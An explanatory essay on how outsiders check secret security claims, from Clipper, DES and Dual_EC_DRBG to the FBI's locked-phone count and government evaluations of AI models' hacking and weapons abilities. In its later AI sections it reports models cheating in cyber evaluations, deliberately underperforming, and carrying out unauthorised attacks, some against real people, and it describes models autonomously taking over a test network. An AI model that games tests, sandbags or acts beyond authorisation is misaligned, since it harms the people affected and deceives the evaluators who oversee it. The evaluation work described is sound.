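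The receiving device did not know the sender's escrowed key, however, so it could check only the LEAF's checksum, not whether the LEAF contained the right conversation key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a program that submitted random LEAFs would find an acceptable one after about 65,536 tries on average. The two parties would then have the full protection of Skipjack, because investigators could not recover the conversation key from the random LEAF.

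In its reply, which Ferguson (1994) circulated on a mailing list as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, NIST accepted that the search would take less than an hour. It pointed out that the technique exposed nobody's messages and was too slow for ordinary telephone calls, as Blaze had written. It added that the designers had fully understood such attacks. Manufacturers had wanted the LEAF to be no longer than 128 bits, which left 16 bits for the checksum after the key and the serial number.

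That defence made the earlier review look less complete. If the designers knew about the weakness, the NSA could have explained it when it briefed the panel on the LEAF in June 1993. The panel may have heard about it and saved it for the final report. In either case, the public learned of it from someone with no access to the classified design. Blaze had a working device, chose his own question and had permission to publish. Some AT&T executives could not understand why he wanted to publish a flaw in a system the company was selling, but his managers at Bell Laboratories supported him. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994), he argued that a small group of cleared experts could not replace normal public scrutiny of a cipher.

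Public scrutiny of Skipjack began when the government released its description on 24 June 1998. Eight days later, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, announced that they could break a version of the cipher in about a million steps if three of its 320 XOR operations (a simple way of combining bits) were removed. Later that year, cryptographers found an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, though it was barely faster than trying every key. Neither attack broke the complete cipher, so the panel had been right that it was sound, but its margin of safety was thinner than a reader of the 1993 report would probably have guessed.

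The panel's approval did little to build support for Clipper. In January 1994, three dozen leading cryptographers asked Clinton to abandon the plan. The government adopted the chip as a federal standard in February. In a Time/CNN poll that March, listed in an archive kept by EFF, a digital rights group, 80% of respondents opposed the chip. In July, a letter from Vice President Gore to Maria Cantwell limited the standard to voice calls, about seven weeks after the *New York Times* put the flaw Blaze had found on its front page. According to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its secure telephone devices by early 1996, including versions without the chip, and most buyers of the Clipper-only version were government customers.

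Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that the plan would have failed anyway because the stored keys were a tempting target and the special hardware was expensive. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists several other explanations for why key escrow ended, including legal challenges, disagreement within the government and companies' fears for their foreign sales. The panel's verdict on the cipher could not have removed any of these obstacles, or the objection to letting the government hold the keys.

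### A board that checked the success stories

Reviewers have also tested claims about the benefits of secret surveillance. These cases show what can happen when outsiders get to read the files behind a security claim, though they did not concern technology controls.

In June 2013 a leak by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Officials defended the programme by citing secret successes. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said that the agency's surveillance had helped to prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events since 2001. The figure, later given as 54, covered both the telephone records programme and a separate one that targeted foreigners' communications.

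The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, investigated. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them for six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The members, who had security clearances, questioned intelligence officials, read classified material about the successes, and heard from critics of the programme at public meetings.

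Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the telephone records. For each one, the Board asked what the records had contributed and whether investigators would have reached the same result without them. This mattered because an agency can truthfully say that it used a tool in a successful investigation even if the tool only confirmed what the police already knew.

The Board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or stop an attack. In one case they had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

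The Board also concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme lacked a proper legal basis and should end. The two dissenters published their reasons. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive programme may be worth keeping even if it has not yet stopped an attack. She was disputing the standard the majority had applied to the secret cases, so readers could judge her argument without seeing the files.

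The Board was one of several influences on what followed. A separate group of advisers appointed by President Obama had already found in December 2013 that the records were not essential to preventing attacks, and Obama announced changes to the programme six days before the Board published its report. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful, and Congress ended the bulk collection the following month. But the Board had weakened the main public argument for the programme by showing how little the telephone records had contributed to the cases on the list.

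### Britain's review of bulk powers

Two years later, a British review of secret surveillance reached a much more favourable conclusion. The government wanted Parliament to pass the Investigatory Powers Bill, which would give several methods of bulk data collection a clearer legal basis. The opposition Labour Party asked for an independent assessment of whether the intelligence agencies needed these methods. In May 2016 the government gave the task to David Anderson, a barrister who was already the official independent reviewer of terrorism laws.

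Anderson examined four powers that the agencies wanted: to intercept large volumes of communications, obtain records of communications in bulk, hold large sets of personal data, and hack many devices abroad at once. He was to judge the operational case for each, meaning whether it helped the agencies and whether they could get the same results another way. He left Parliament to decide whether the safeguards were good enough and whether the intrusion into privacy was acceptable.

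Everyone on his small team had a security clearance. The team included a technical expert who had worked at GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a former intelligence director at the National Crime Agency, and a barrister with experience as a special advocate. The barrister's job was to challenge the agencies' evidence, which partly made up for the absence of an opponent. The team studied about 60 secret case studies and the intelligence reports behind them, and questioned the officials involved. It also read assessments of the powers that the agencies had written for their own use.

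The review, published in August 2016, found a proven operational case for the first three powers. Other methods could sometimes have produced the same result, but they would often have been slower, more expensive, more dangerous or more intrusive. Anderson found a distinct but not yet proven case for bulk hacking, which the agencies had yet to use. He published summaries of many of the case studies with the sensitive details removed. Parliament passed the bill that November with all four powers and the panel of technical advisers that Anderson had recommended.

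The civil liberties group Liberty rejected the review. It complained that the work was rushed, that former agency staff were in effect assessing their own work and that Anderson had previously supported bulk powers. He had accepted the case for bulk collection in a 2015 report, so the government knew his views when it chose him to lead the review. But the different verdicts on the American and British programmes don't show that Anderson was more lenient than the American board. He was assessing much broader powers, used mostly against targets abroad, and a power can produce valuable foreign intelligence even if it fails to uncover plots at home.

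### Who gets to test AI models

AI developers now let outside bodies test some of their models for dangerous capabilities. Unlike someone reviewing an intelligence file, these evaluators can usually run their own experiments, but in most cases the developer decides whether to give them access.

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation, in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years. According to an index of the institute's publications, AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily and has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers may give AISI a model before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off so that it can measure what the model can do.

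The institute publishes only some of its findings under its own name. In early 2024 it said it would publish selected results and leave out proprietary or sensitive information and anything that affected national security. Its index has reports on only some of the systems it has studied, and some of its other findings appear in the developers' own documents. A reader therefore can't tell whether an unpublished result was unremarkable, dangerous or embarrassing.

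The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the agency that recruited the Skipjack panel. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart published joint tests of a model from each company. They have also jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it worse at hacking than the leading American models. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an evaluator doesn't need the developer's permission to test it or publish the results. A US government body may still have its own reasons to welcome a finding that American models are ahead.

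METR, a non-profit research group in California, has no official powers and also depends on developers for early access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR test the model, read its written reasoning and ask about its development. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said that its other published reports had not been subject to it. Readers could therefore take into account that OpenAI might have blocked a more critical report, though they could not know what that report would have contained.

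### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results that supported OpenAI's warning about its own products. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier and rated its hacking ability "Critical". Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model could reach that level if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

AISI tested something close to this on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

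| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models worked without human help. They tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

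Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds against this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed in all 12 independent runs less than 5% of the time. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed against other companies.

The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching for intruders and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might have detected an intruder within 15 hours and cut off its access.

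AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. An outside assessment is useful because a developer might play down a danger to avoid restrictions, or exaggerate it for publicity, as Sam Altman accused Anthropic of doing in April. AISI doesn't sell models, and it designed the test itself. It could describe the test in a public technical report because an attack on an invented network gives criminals much less help than an attack on a real one. In response, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such models had changed the risks they face.

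However, the rating concerns what the models can do. AISI's test did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a determined criminal, and its support for the rating does not mean AISI endorsed the decision to release the models.

### Captured reviewers and selected files

Critics of cleared review often argue that reviewers come to share the outlook of the people they review. The agency invites reviewers in, explains the subject and treats them as insiders, and they may hope to be invited again. The Skipjack panel praised NSA staff for being forthcoming and relied on them to program its tests. An AI evaluator has a similar reason to stay on good terms with a developer, which may deny it access to the next model.

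A reviewer who leans towards the agency can still be informative. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer's confirmation raised a listener's belief in a threat from 44% to 78%, and a refusal lowered it to 9%. Suppose a friendly reviewer confirms 99% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Confirmation then raises belief only to 56%, but a refusal lowers it to about 2%, because this reviewer hardly ever rejects a true claim. Likewise, approval is most persuasive when it comes from a known sceptic. An agency that is sure of its evidence therefore has good reason to invite its critics, though they may decline, as six of the 11 experts invited to examine Skipjack did.

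A reviewer can also earn trust by publishing unwelcome findings. AISI has reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It has also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An institute that cared only about its reputation and its relations with developers would have preferred to keep both findings quiet. Still, the public sees only the findings AISI chose to release.

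Selected evidence can mislead even a fully independent reviewer. Suppose an agency has used a surveillance power in 1,000 investigations and it made a difference in 20. If the agency chooses 12 files for the reviewer, all 12 may be successes. A reviewer who picked 60 files at random would expect to find about one success. The reviewer could learn from the agency's selection that the power sometimes works, but not how often.

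This problem affects favourable verdicts much more than unfavourable ones. American officials had good reason to put their best cases on the list of 54, yet the Board found little in the 12 that involved telephone records. Anderson's approval is more open to the objection because the agencies supplied his case studies. The internal documents were his best protection, since officials have less reason to exaggerate when they assess a method for colleagues than when they defend it to a reviewer.

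AI evaluators avoid part of the problem by producing their own evidence. OpenAI, for example, did not choose the runs on Zero Energy. But a developer could supply an early version of a model that behaves differently from the one it later sells, and AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. A model's behavior can also distort the results. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which could make a model look more capable than it is, and it has studied how to detect models that deliberately perform badly. Evaluators can catch some of this by reading records of what the model did, if the developer gives them the records and enough time.

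Legal protection would make it easier for reviewers to disagree, but it has limits. The American board's members had fixed terms and security clearances, and some had publicly dissented. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving it without the quorum it needed to begin new investigations.

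## What later disclosure showed about earlier secret claims

Outsiders sometimes see an agency's secret evidence years after they had to decide whether to believe it. What they find affects how they judge the agency's next claim and can make them reconsider its old ones. In the mid-1970s, for example, academics suspected that the NSA had tampered with a new cipher. The NSA's own declassified history attributes this suspicion largely to timing, because congressional committees had just investigated the intelligence agencies and the public remembered the accusations better than the findings that cleared the NSA.

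### The Data Encryption Standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that originated in 1973, when the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked industry for a way to encrypt unclassified government data. IBM eventually submitted a design based on an earlier one called Lucifer, and the NSA evaluated it for the Bureau. The NSA also gave a security clearance to IBM's Walter Tuchman, who later sat on the Skipjack panel, so that he could work with NSA staff.

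The Bureau published the whole algorithm and adopted it in 1977. But nobody explained how the designers had chosen its S-boxes, eight tables that each turn six bits into four. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that isn't linear, so bad choices would make the cipher easy to break. Critics also disliked the key's length, 56 bits compared with Lucifer's 128. Some suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

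At a workshop in September 1977, participants complained that they could not fully assess DES without the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had found sensitive information in its tests and had asked the company not to discuss it. The reply was essentially true, but a company hiding a trapdoor could have given the same one.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the dispute and published an *Unclassified Summary* (1978) of a longer classified study. It concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but had indirectly helped to develop the S-boxes and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. The summary did not reveal the design criteria, so critics had to trust the committee instead of the NSA. According to the NSA's history, this "clean bill of health" did little to quiet the academics.

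Better evidence came in the early 1990s, when two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results within each pair. Some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker uses them to work out the key. The attack worked well against several ciphers but poorly against DES.

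Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He disclosed that IBM's team had known about the attack by 1974 and built DES to resist it. One of the secret design criteria required that, of the 32 pairs of six-bit inputs with any chosen difference, no more than eight produce the same output difference. An attacker who predicts how a difference will pass through one S-box is therefore right at most a quarter of the time. If the attack involves ten S-boxes and the predictions are independent, the chance that all ten are right is at most about one in a million. The full attack needs the target to encrypt roughly 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

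IBM had kept the S-box design criteria secret after talks with the NSA because publishing them would have revealed an attack useful against many other ciphers. Readers could check Coppersmith's account of the criteria against the S-boxes, which had been public since the 1970s. Other researchers had already worked out several of the criteria on their own.

No one could check what else the NSA might have known. *An Open Source Analysis of NSA Cryptologic Capabilities* (Dillinger, 2015) quotes a mailing-list contributor, Dave Howe, who suggested that the NSA strengthened DES against this attack only because IBM also knew about it. Howe thought the agency might have left DES open to a second attack if it believed nobody else had discovered it. He was speculating, but his suggestion shows how someone can accept that a secret was benign and remain suspicious.

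The shortened key served the NSA's other interest, codebreaking. The NSA's history describes a dispute within the agency over whether to help with the standard. One side argued that securing American communications mattered more than reading foreign ones. Once the agency had decided to help, it discussed how to limit the damage to its codebreaking. A less censored release of the history adds that the NSA tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each eight-bit cut makes it 256 times faster to try every key.

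Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, reviewed this history in an assessment published in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He knew of no technical reason for the shorter key, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast, and he thought the choice might be an early sign of the NSA's "mixed motives". The two changes make sense together if the agency wanted a cipher that would resist clever attacks but that an organisation with enough computers could eventually break.

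Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years, and nobody publicly broke a DES key in that time. But the government kept the standard for much longer, and by 1998 a civil liberties group could afford a machine capable of searching every key.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

A decade after Coppersmith's paper, the NSA supplied NIST with a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. A cryptographer could reasonably have concluded from the paper that unexplained numbers from the NSA tend to have hidden strengths, but that conclusion would have been badly misleading about this generator. Encryption programs make their keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

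The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, and a secret number, s, called its state. To produce output, it multiplies Q by s and releases most of one coordinate of the resulting point. To get its next state, it multiplies P by s and takes a coordinate of that point. Nobody knows a practical way to recover s from either resulting point, so the output should reveal nothing about future output.

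The protection fails if someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can recover the point sQ from one block of output by trying at most 65,536 values for the 16 bits that the generator leaves out. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, because d × sQ = s × dQ = sP. The coordinate of sP is the next state, which the person can use to calculate later output. Whoever chose P and Q could easily have chosen them in a way that let them know d.

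*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs how the generator became a standard. Bernstein is the mathematician who had sued over the export rules. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key would open the back door. He added that there was another way to generate Q that would have made such a key very hard to know, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

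Members of an industry standards committee that included NIST and the NSA learned of the possible back door in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that some existing devices already used them. NIST published the generator in June 2006. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points, but NIST advised against doing so and would not certify products that used them.

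In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a conference that whoever had made the generator's points might hold a back door. They did not say that anyone had put it there on purpose, as GCN (2013) later noted. That November, Schneier alerted a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* and recommended against using the generator. NIST replied that it would not withdraw the standard because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers. This was consistent with the mathematics, which proved that a back door was possible but could not show whether the NSA had kept the key to it.

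Most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual_EC_DRBG, a slow and suspect random number generator. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. The *New York Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the generator's flaw. Within days, NIST told people to stop using the generator, and it later removed it from the standard. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in RSA's widely used encryption library.

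In 2014 Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the back door in the Dual EC random number generator would work in practice. They replaced the generator's elliptic curve points in several commercial libraries with their own, for which they knew the secret number relating the points. Against one version of RSA's library, a small computer cluster recovered the generator's state in less than three seconds.

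Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows d for the original points. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so slow. His account is hard to reconcile with the NSA paying RSA to make the generator the default. Felten considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. The agency's phrase "a secure, classified way" may still have been literally accurate, because an agency with such a trapdoor would guard the secret carefully.

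### The FBI's locked phones

The FBI had warned since 2014 that criminals were "going dark", meaning that encryption stopped investigators from reading evidence they had a legal right to see. Some officials wanted a technology control that would force companies to provide access. According to the ABA Journal, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, supported the warning in January 2018 by saying that the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year, each "tied to a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim, a specific threat". Outsiders could not examine the case records behind the total.

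Officials and legislators repeated the figure for about seven months, according to WLRN (2018). On 22 May 2018, the *Washington Post* reported that it was wrong. Meyer (2018) put the real number between 1,000 and 2,000. An internal FBI estimate was close to 1,200, which would mean the bureau had overstated the number more than sixfold.

The FBI blamed the inflated count on programming errors. It had combined three databases, counted some phones more than once, and missed the mistake in testing. Pfefferkorn (2018), in *Why Jimmy Can't Count*, cites a *Forbes* report that a contractor had also counted encrypted apps and files as devices. Pfefferkorn, a critic of the FBI's encryption policy, was willing to believe that nobody had lied, but she suspected that people who wanted a large number had not checked carefully the one they got. The Justice Department's inspector general had recently described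 similar behaviour in the FBI's dispute with Apple over a dead gunman's iPhone. One section chief, who wanted a court to force Apple to help, had made little effort to find out whether an outside company could open the phone.

Uneven checking of this kind can distort an agency's figures even if everyone is honest. Suppose analysts produce 20 faulty counts, ten too high and ten too low. Low figures seem surprising, so they catch nine of the low counts but only one of the high ones. Nine of the ten errors they publish will then exaggerate the threat.

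Nextgov's *FBI Stands Firm on ‘Going Dark’ Problem While Acknowledging Inflated Data* (2018) reported that the bureau stood by its warning. The bureau had some grounds for this, since 1,200 locked phones could still obstruct many investigations. But it had used the larger figure to argue that the problem was severe, and Pfefferkorn notes that it had asked Congress for $21.6 million partly on that basis.

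### Eight claims and the missing error rate

The table lists these cases alongside four others: the Skipjack cipher, the NSA's telephone records, the accident report in *Reynolds*, and GPT-2, an AI language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse.

| Claim | How outsiders came to check it | Approximate wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES: the S-boxes hid no weakness | Academics rediscovered an attack and a designer explained the criteria | 17 years | Upheld |
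| DES: a 56-bit key was long enough | A civil liberties group built a machine to search every key | 21 years | Partly upheld |
| Dual_EC_DRBG: the NSA's points were safe to use | Leak | 7 years | Refuted |
| FBI: nearly 7,800 locked phones in a year | Press report and official admission | 7 months | Refuted |
| Skipjack: no significant shortcut for breaking the cipher | Declassification | 5 years | Upheld |
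| Telephone records: the programme helped to prevent attacks | Leak, then an independent board | Under a year | Refuted |
| *Reynolds*: releasing the accident report would endanger national security | Declassification | 50 years | Refuted |
| GPT-2: releasing the full model could lead to serious misuse | The developer released it | 9 months | Partly upheld |

Some of these conclusions are debatable. The evidence against Dual_EC_DRBG is very strong but circumstantial, and in *Reynolds* a court accepted that the government might have had some other sensitive information in mind.

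Four of the eight claims failed, but that doesn't mean about half of all secret claims are false. People usually learn about a secret claim because something has gone wrong. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 secret claims, of which 100 are false, and that leaks, lawsuits and scandals expose 9% of the false claims but only 1% of the sound ones. The public would see nine false claims and nine sound ones, and might conclude that half of the agency's secret claims are false when only 10% are.

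The bias could also run the other way. If 900 of the claims were false, and the agency kept 99% of those secret but publicised 9% of the 100 sound ones, the public would again see nine of each. The same public record could therefore come from an agency that is usually right or from one that is usually wrong.

Sound secret claims often stay hidden because the information behind them is still useful. When the National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008) made parts of the NSA's history public, the *Wall Street Journal* joked in a headline that the spies' successes were "[Redacted]". Sound claims also attract less attention when they come out. Felten credits the NSA with improving an early version of the Secure Hash Algorithm, a standard method for detecting changes to a file. The agency gave little explanation at the time,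 and academics later found that the original was weaker. Few people outside cryptography have heard of this case, while the Dual_EC_DRBG affair made international news.

False claims can stay hidden too. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that investigators of suspected back doors almost never get absolute proof, because an innocent mistake could usually explain the evidence. "You don't get a Snowden every day," he adds. To measure how often an agency's secret claims are wrong, someone would have to list the claims as the agency made them and later check every claim in a random sample, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

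### Who or what people stop trusting

Even if the table were a fair sample, listeners would have to decide which past claims are relevant to a new one. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next claim will be sound by adding one to the number of sound claims so far, adding two to the total number of claims, and dividing the first result by the second. Leaving aside the DES key, the table has four claims involving the NSA, two upheld and two refuted, which gives 3/6, or 50%. If a listener counts only the three about the safety of a cipher or generator, the estimate rises to 3/5, or 60%. If the new claim is about the benefits of surveillance, the only relevant past claim is the refuted one about telephone records, and the estimate falls to 1/3.

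When the NSA proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, as international standards, experts seem to have judged them mainly by who had proposed them. Menn (2017), in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, reports that specialists from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. No one had shown that either was weak. When Reuters asked the agency whether it could break them, officials replied, "We firmly believe they are secure." The NSA agreed to drop all but the strongest versions, and in 2018 the standards body removed those from the disputed standard as well.

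The exposure of Dual_EC_DRBG also led people to reconsider older standards. NIST had long recommended 15 elliptic curves that the NSA had generated for digital signatures. The method prevented the NSA from choosing a particular curve, but the agency could have tried many starting values until one produced a curve with a flaw that only it knew. If one curve in a million had such a flaw, the agency would have needed about a million tries. Felten found no evidence that this had happened, but he could not rule it out and recommended that NIST generate new curves through a public process.

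NIST lost credibility even though most cryptographers believed it had acted in good faith. Its mistake was to trust the NSA on a subject its own staff knew little about. According to Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, NIST responded by deciding to name the NSA as an author wherever it had been one, to answer every comment in public and to accept NSA algorithms only after outside experts had analysed them. Kelsey doubted that new procedures would be enough without more independent expertise and a change in NIST's culture.

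Distrust of the FBI was narrower, at least in Pfefferkorn's account. She thought the bureau had ruined its credibility on encryption, but did not say the same of its other work or blame Wray in particular. It makes sense to judge an agency topic by topic if its motives differ across topics. The NSA's advice, for example, deserves most suspicion where its codemaking and codebreaking jobs conflict. Which official is speaking matters less if others prepared the figures, though an official who has misled people before will find it hard to persuade them on any subject. These cases can't show which kind of distrust is most common, because the agency, the official and the topic never varied separately.

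Outsiders can still check some claims made by an institution with a mixed record. NIST could have generated new points for Dual_EC_DRBG in public, so that users would not have had to rely on the NSA's honesty. A NIST employee told Felten and his fellow reviewers that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor when it should have asked whether to adopt an algorithm that could have one. Officials cannot always remove the need for trust in this way, since changing a cipher's design would not show whether a foreign army was using it.

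An institution that keeps its evidence secret can also be credible when it makes a claim that hurts its own case. After the FBI admitted its error, outsiders still could not inspect its records, but they had more reason to believe its figure of 1,200 locked phones than its earlier figure of 7,775, because the bureau would have preferred the larger number.

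## Dangerous-capability findings that AI developers do not publish in full

An AI developer's warning that its own model is too dangerous to sell can attract customers and investors, even though the developer seems to be arguing against its own interest, as the FBI did when it corrected its count of locked phones. Outsiders rarely see the tests behind such a warning.

OpenAI gave the first well-known warning of this kind in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, and feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. The company published a paper, sample texts and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model and the training data and code. It released larger versions in stages until November, when it made the full model available for anyone to test and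 said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but little harm had appeared.

### A risk that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant to stop people using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main worry was biological weapons. Anthropic's safety policy requires these safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, or when the company has not established that the model is far enough below that level. According to *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Opus 4 met the second condition, because the company had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards. Anthropic later called the decision precautionary and attributed it to the model's improving performance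 in tests.

Failing to rule out a risk is different from finding one. Suppose a company scores models from 0 to 100 on how much they help a novice work towards a biological weapon, treats 60 or above as dangerous, and has scores that can be wrong by up to 15 points in either direction. If a model scores 80, its true level is at least 65, so the company has found a risk. If another scores 50, its true level could be anywhere from 35 to 65, so the company hasn't found a risk but can't rule one out.

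Later evidence that the model was harmless would refute the first claim but not the second, in which the company said only that it did not yet know. The second claim is also easier to make after poor testing. If the scores could be wrong by 35 points, the company could not clear even a model that scored 30. To judge such a claim, an outsider needs to know how good the tests were as well as how the model did.

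Safeguards added as a precaution are weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than safeguards added after a confirmed finding. If a company adds safeguards whenever it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, outsiders can infer from the safeguards only that its estimate was above 5%. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Users would notice no difference, but Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It could hardly say that of a model that had clearly passed the threshold.

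Anthropic's announcement explained the rule and described the safeguards but gave no test scores. A separate document summarised the tests but omitted the dangerous questions and answers. The restriction was mild, since anyone could still use Opus 4. Automated filters called classifiers blocked a narrow range of requests about weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic gave up few sales, so its decision was weak as a costly signal.

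A later model provided stronger evidence of biological ability. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Anthropic's newest models outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapy, and shell assembly is the easiest of its traits to predict, so the result falls far short of showing that the models could help build a weapon. It also doesn't show whether Opus 4 was dangerous a year earlier.

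### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic claimed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was dangerous because it could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that could use the model to secure their systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and said it did not plan to make this version generally available.

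An attacker must find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a program or take control of it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for the restriction. All five of the paper's authors also worked on the main technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both models tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

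Anthropic also described a few repaired flaws in enough detail for other engineers to check. One was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and records in a table which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 marks a part that has not yet been assigned to a slice. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, but an attacker could build a frame with 65,536, so that one slice would have the same number as the marker. The program would then treat an empty position as part of that slice and write data outside its proper memory. Human reviewers and automated tests had missed this for 16 years. But Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack, so it is better evidence of the model's skill at finding flaws than of the danger the model posed.

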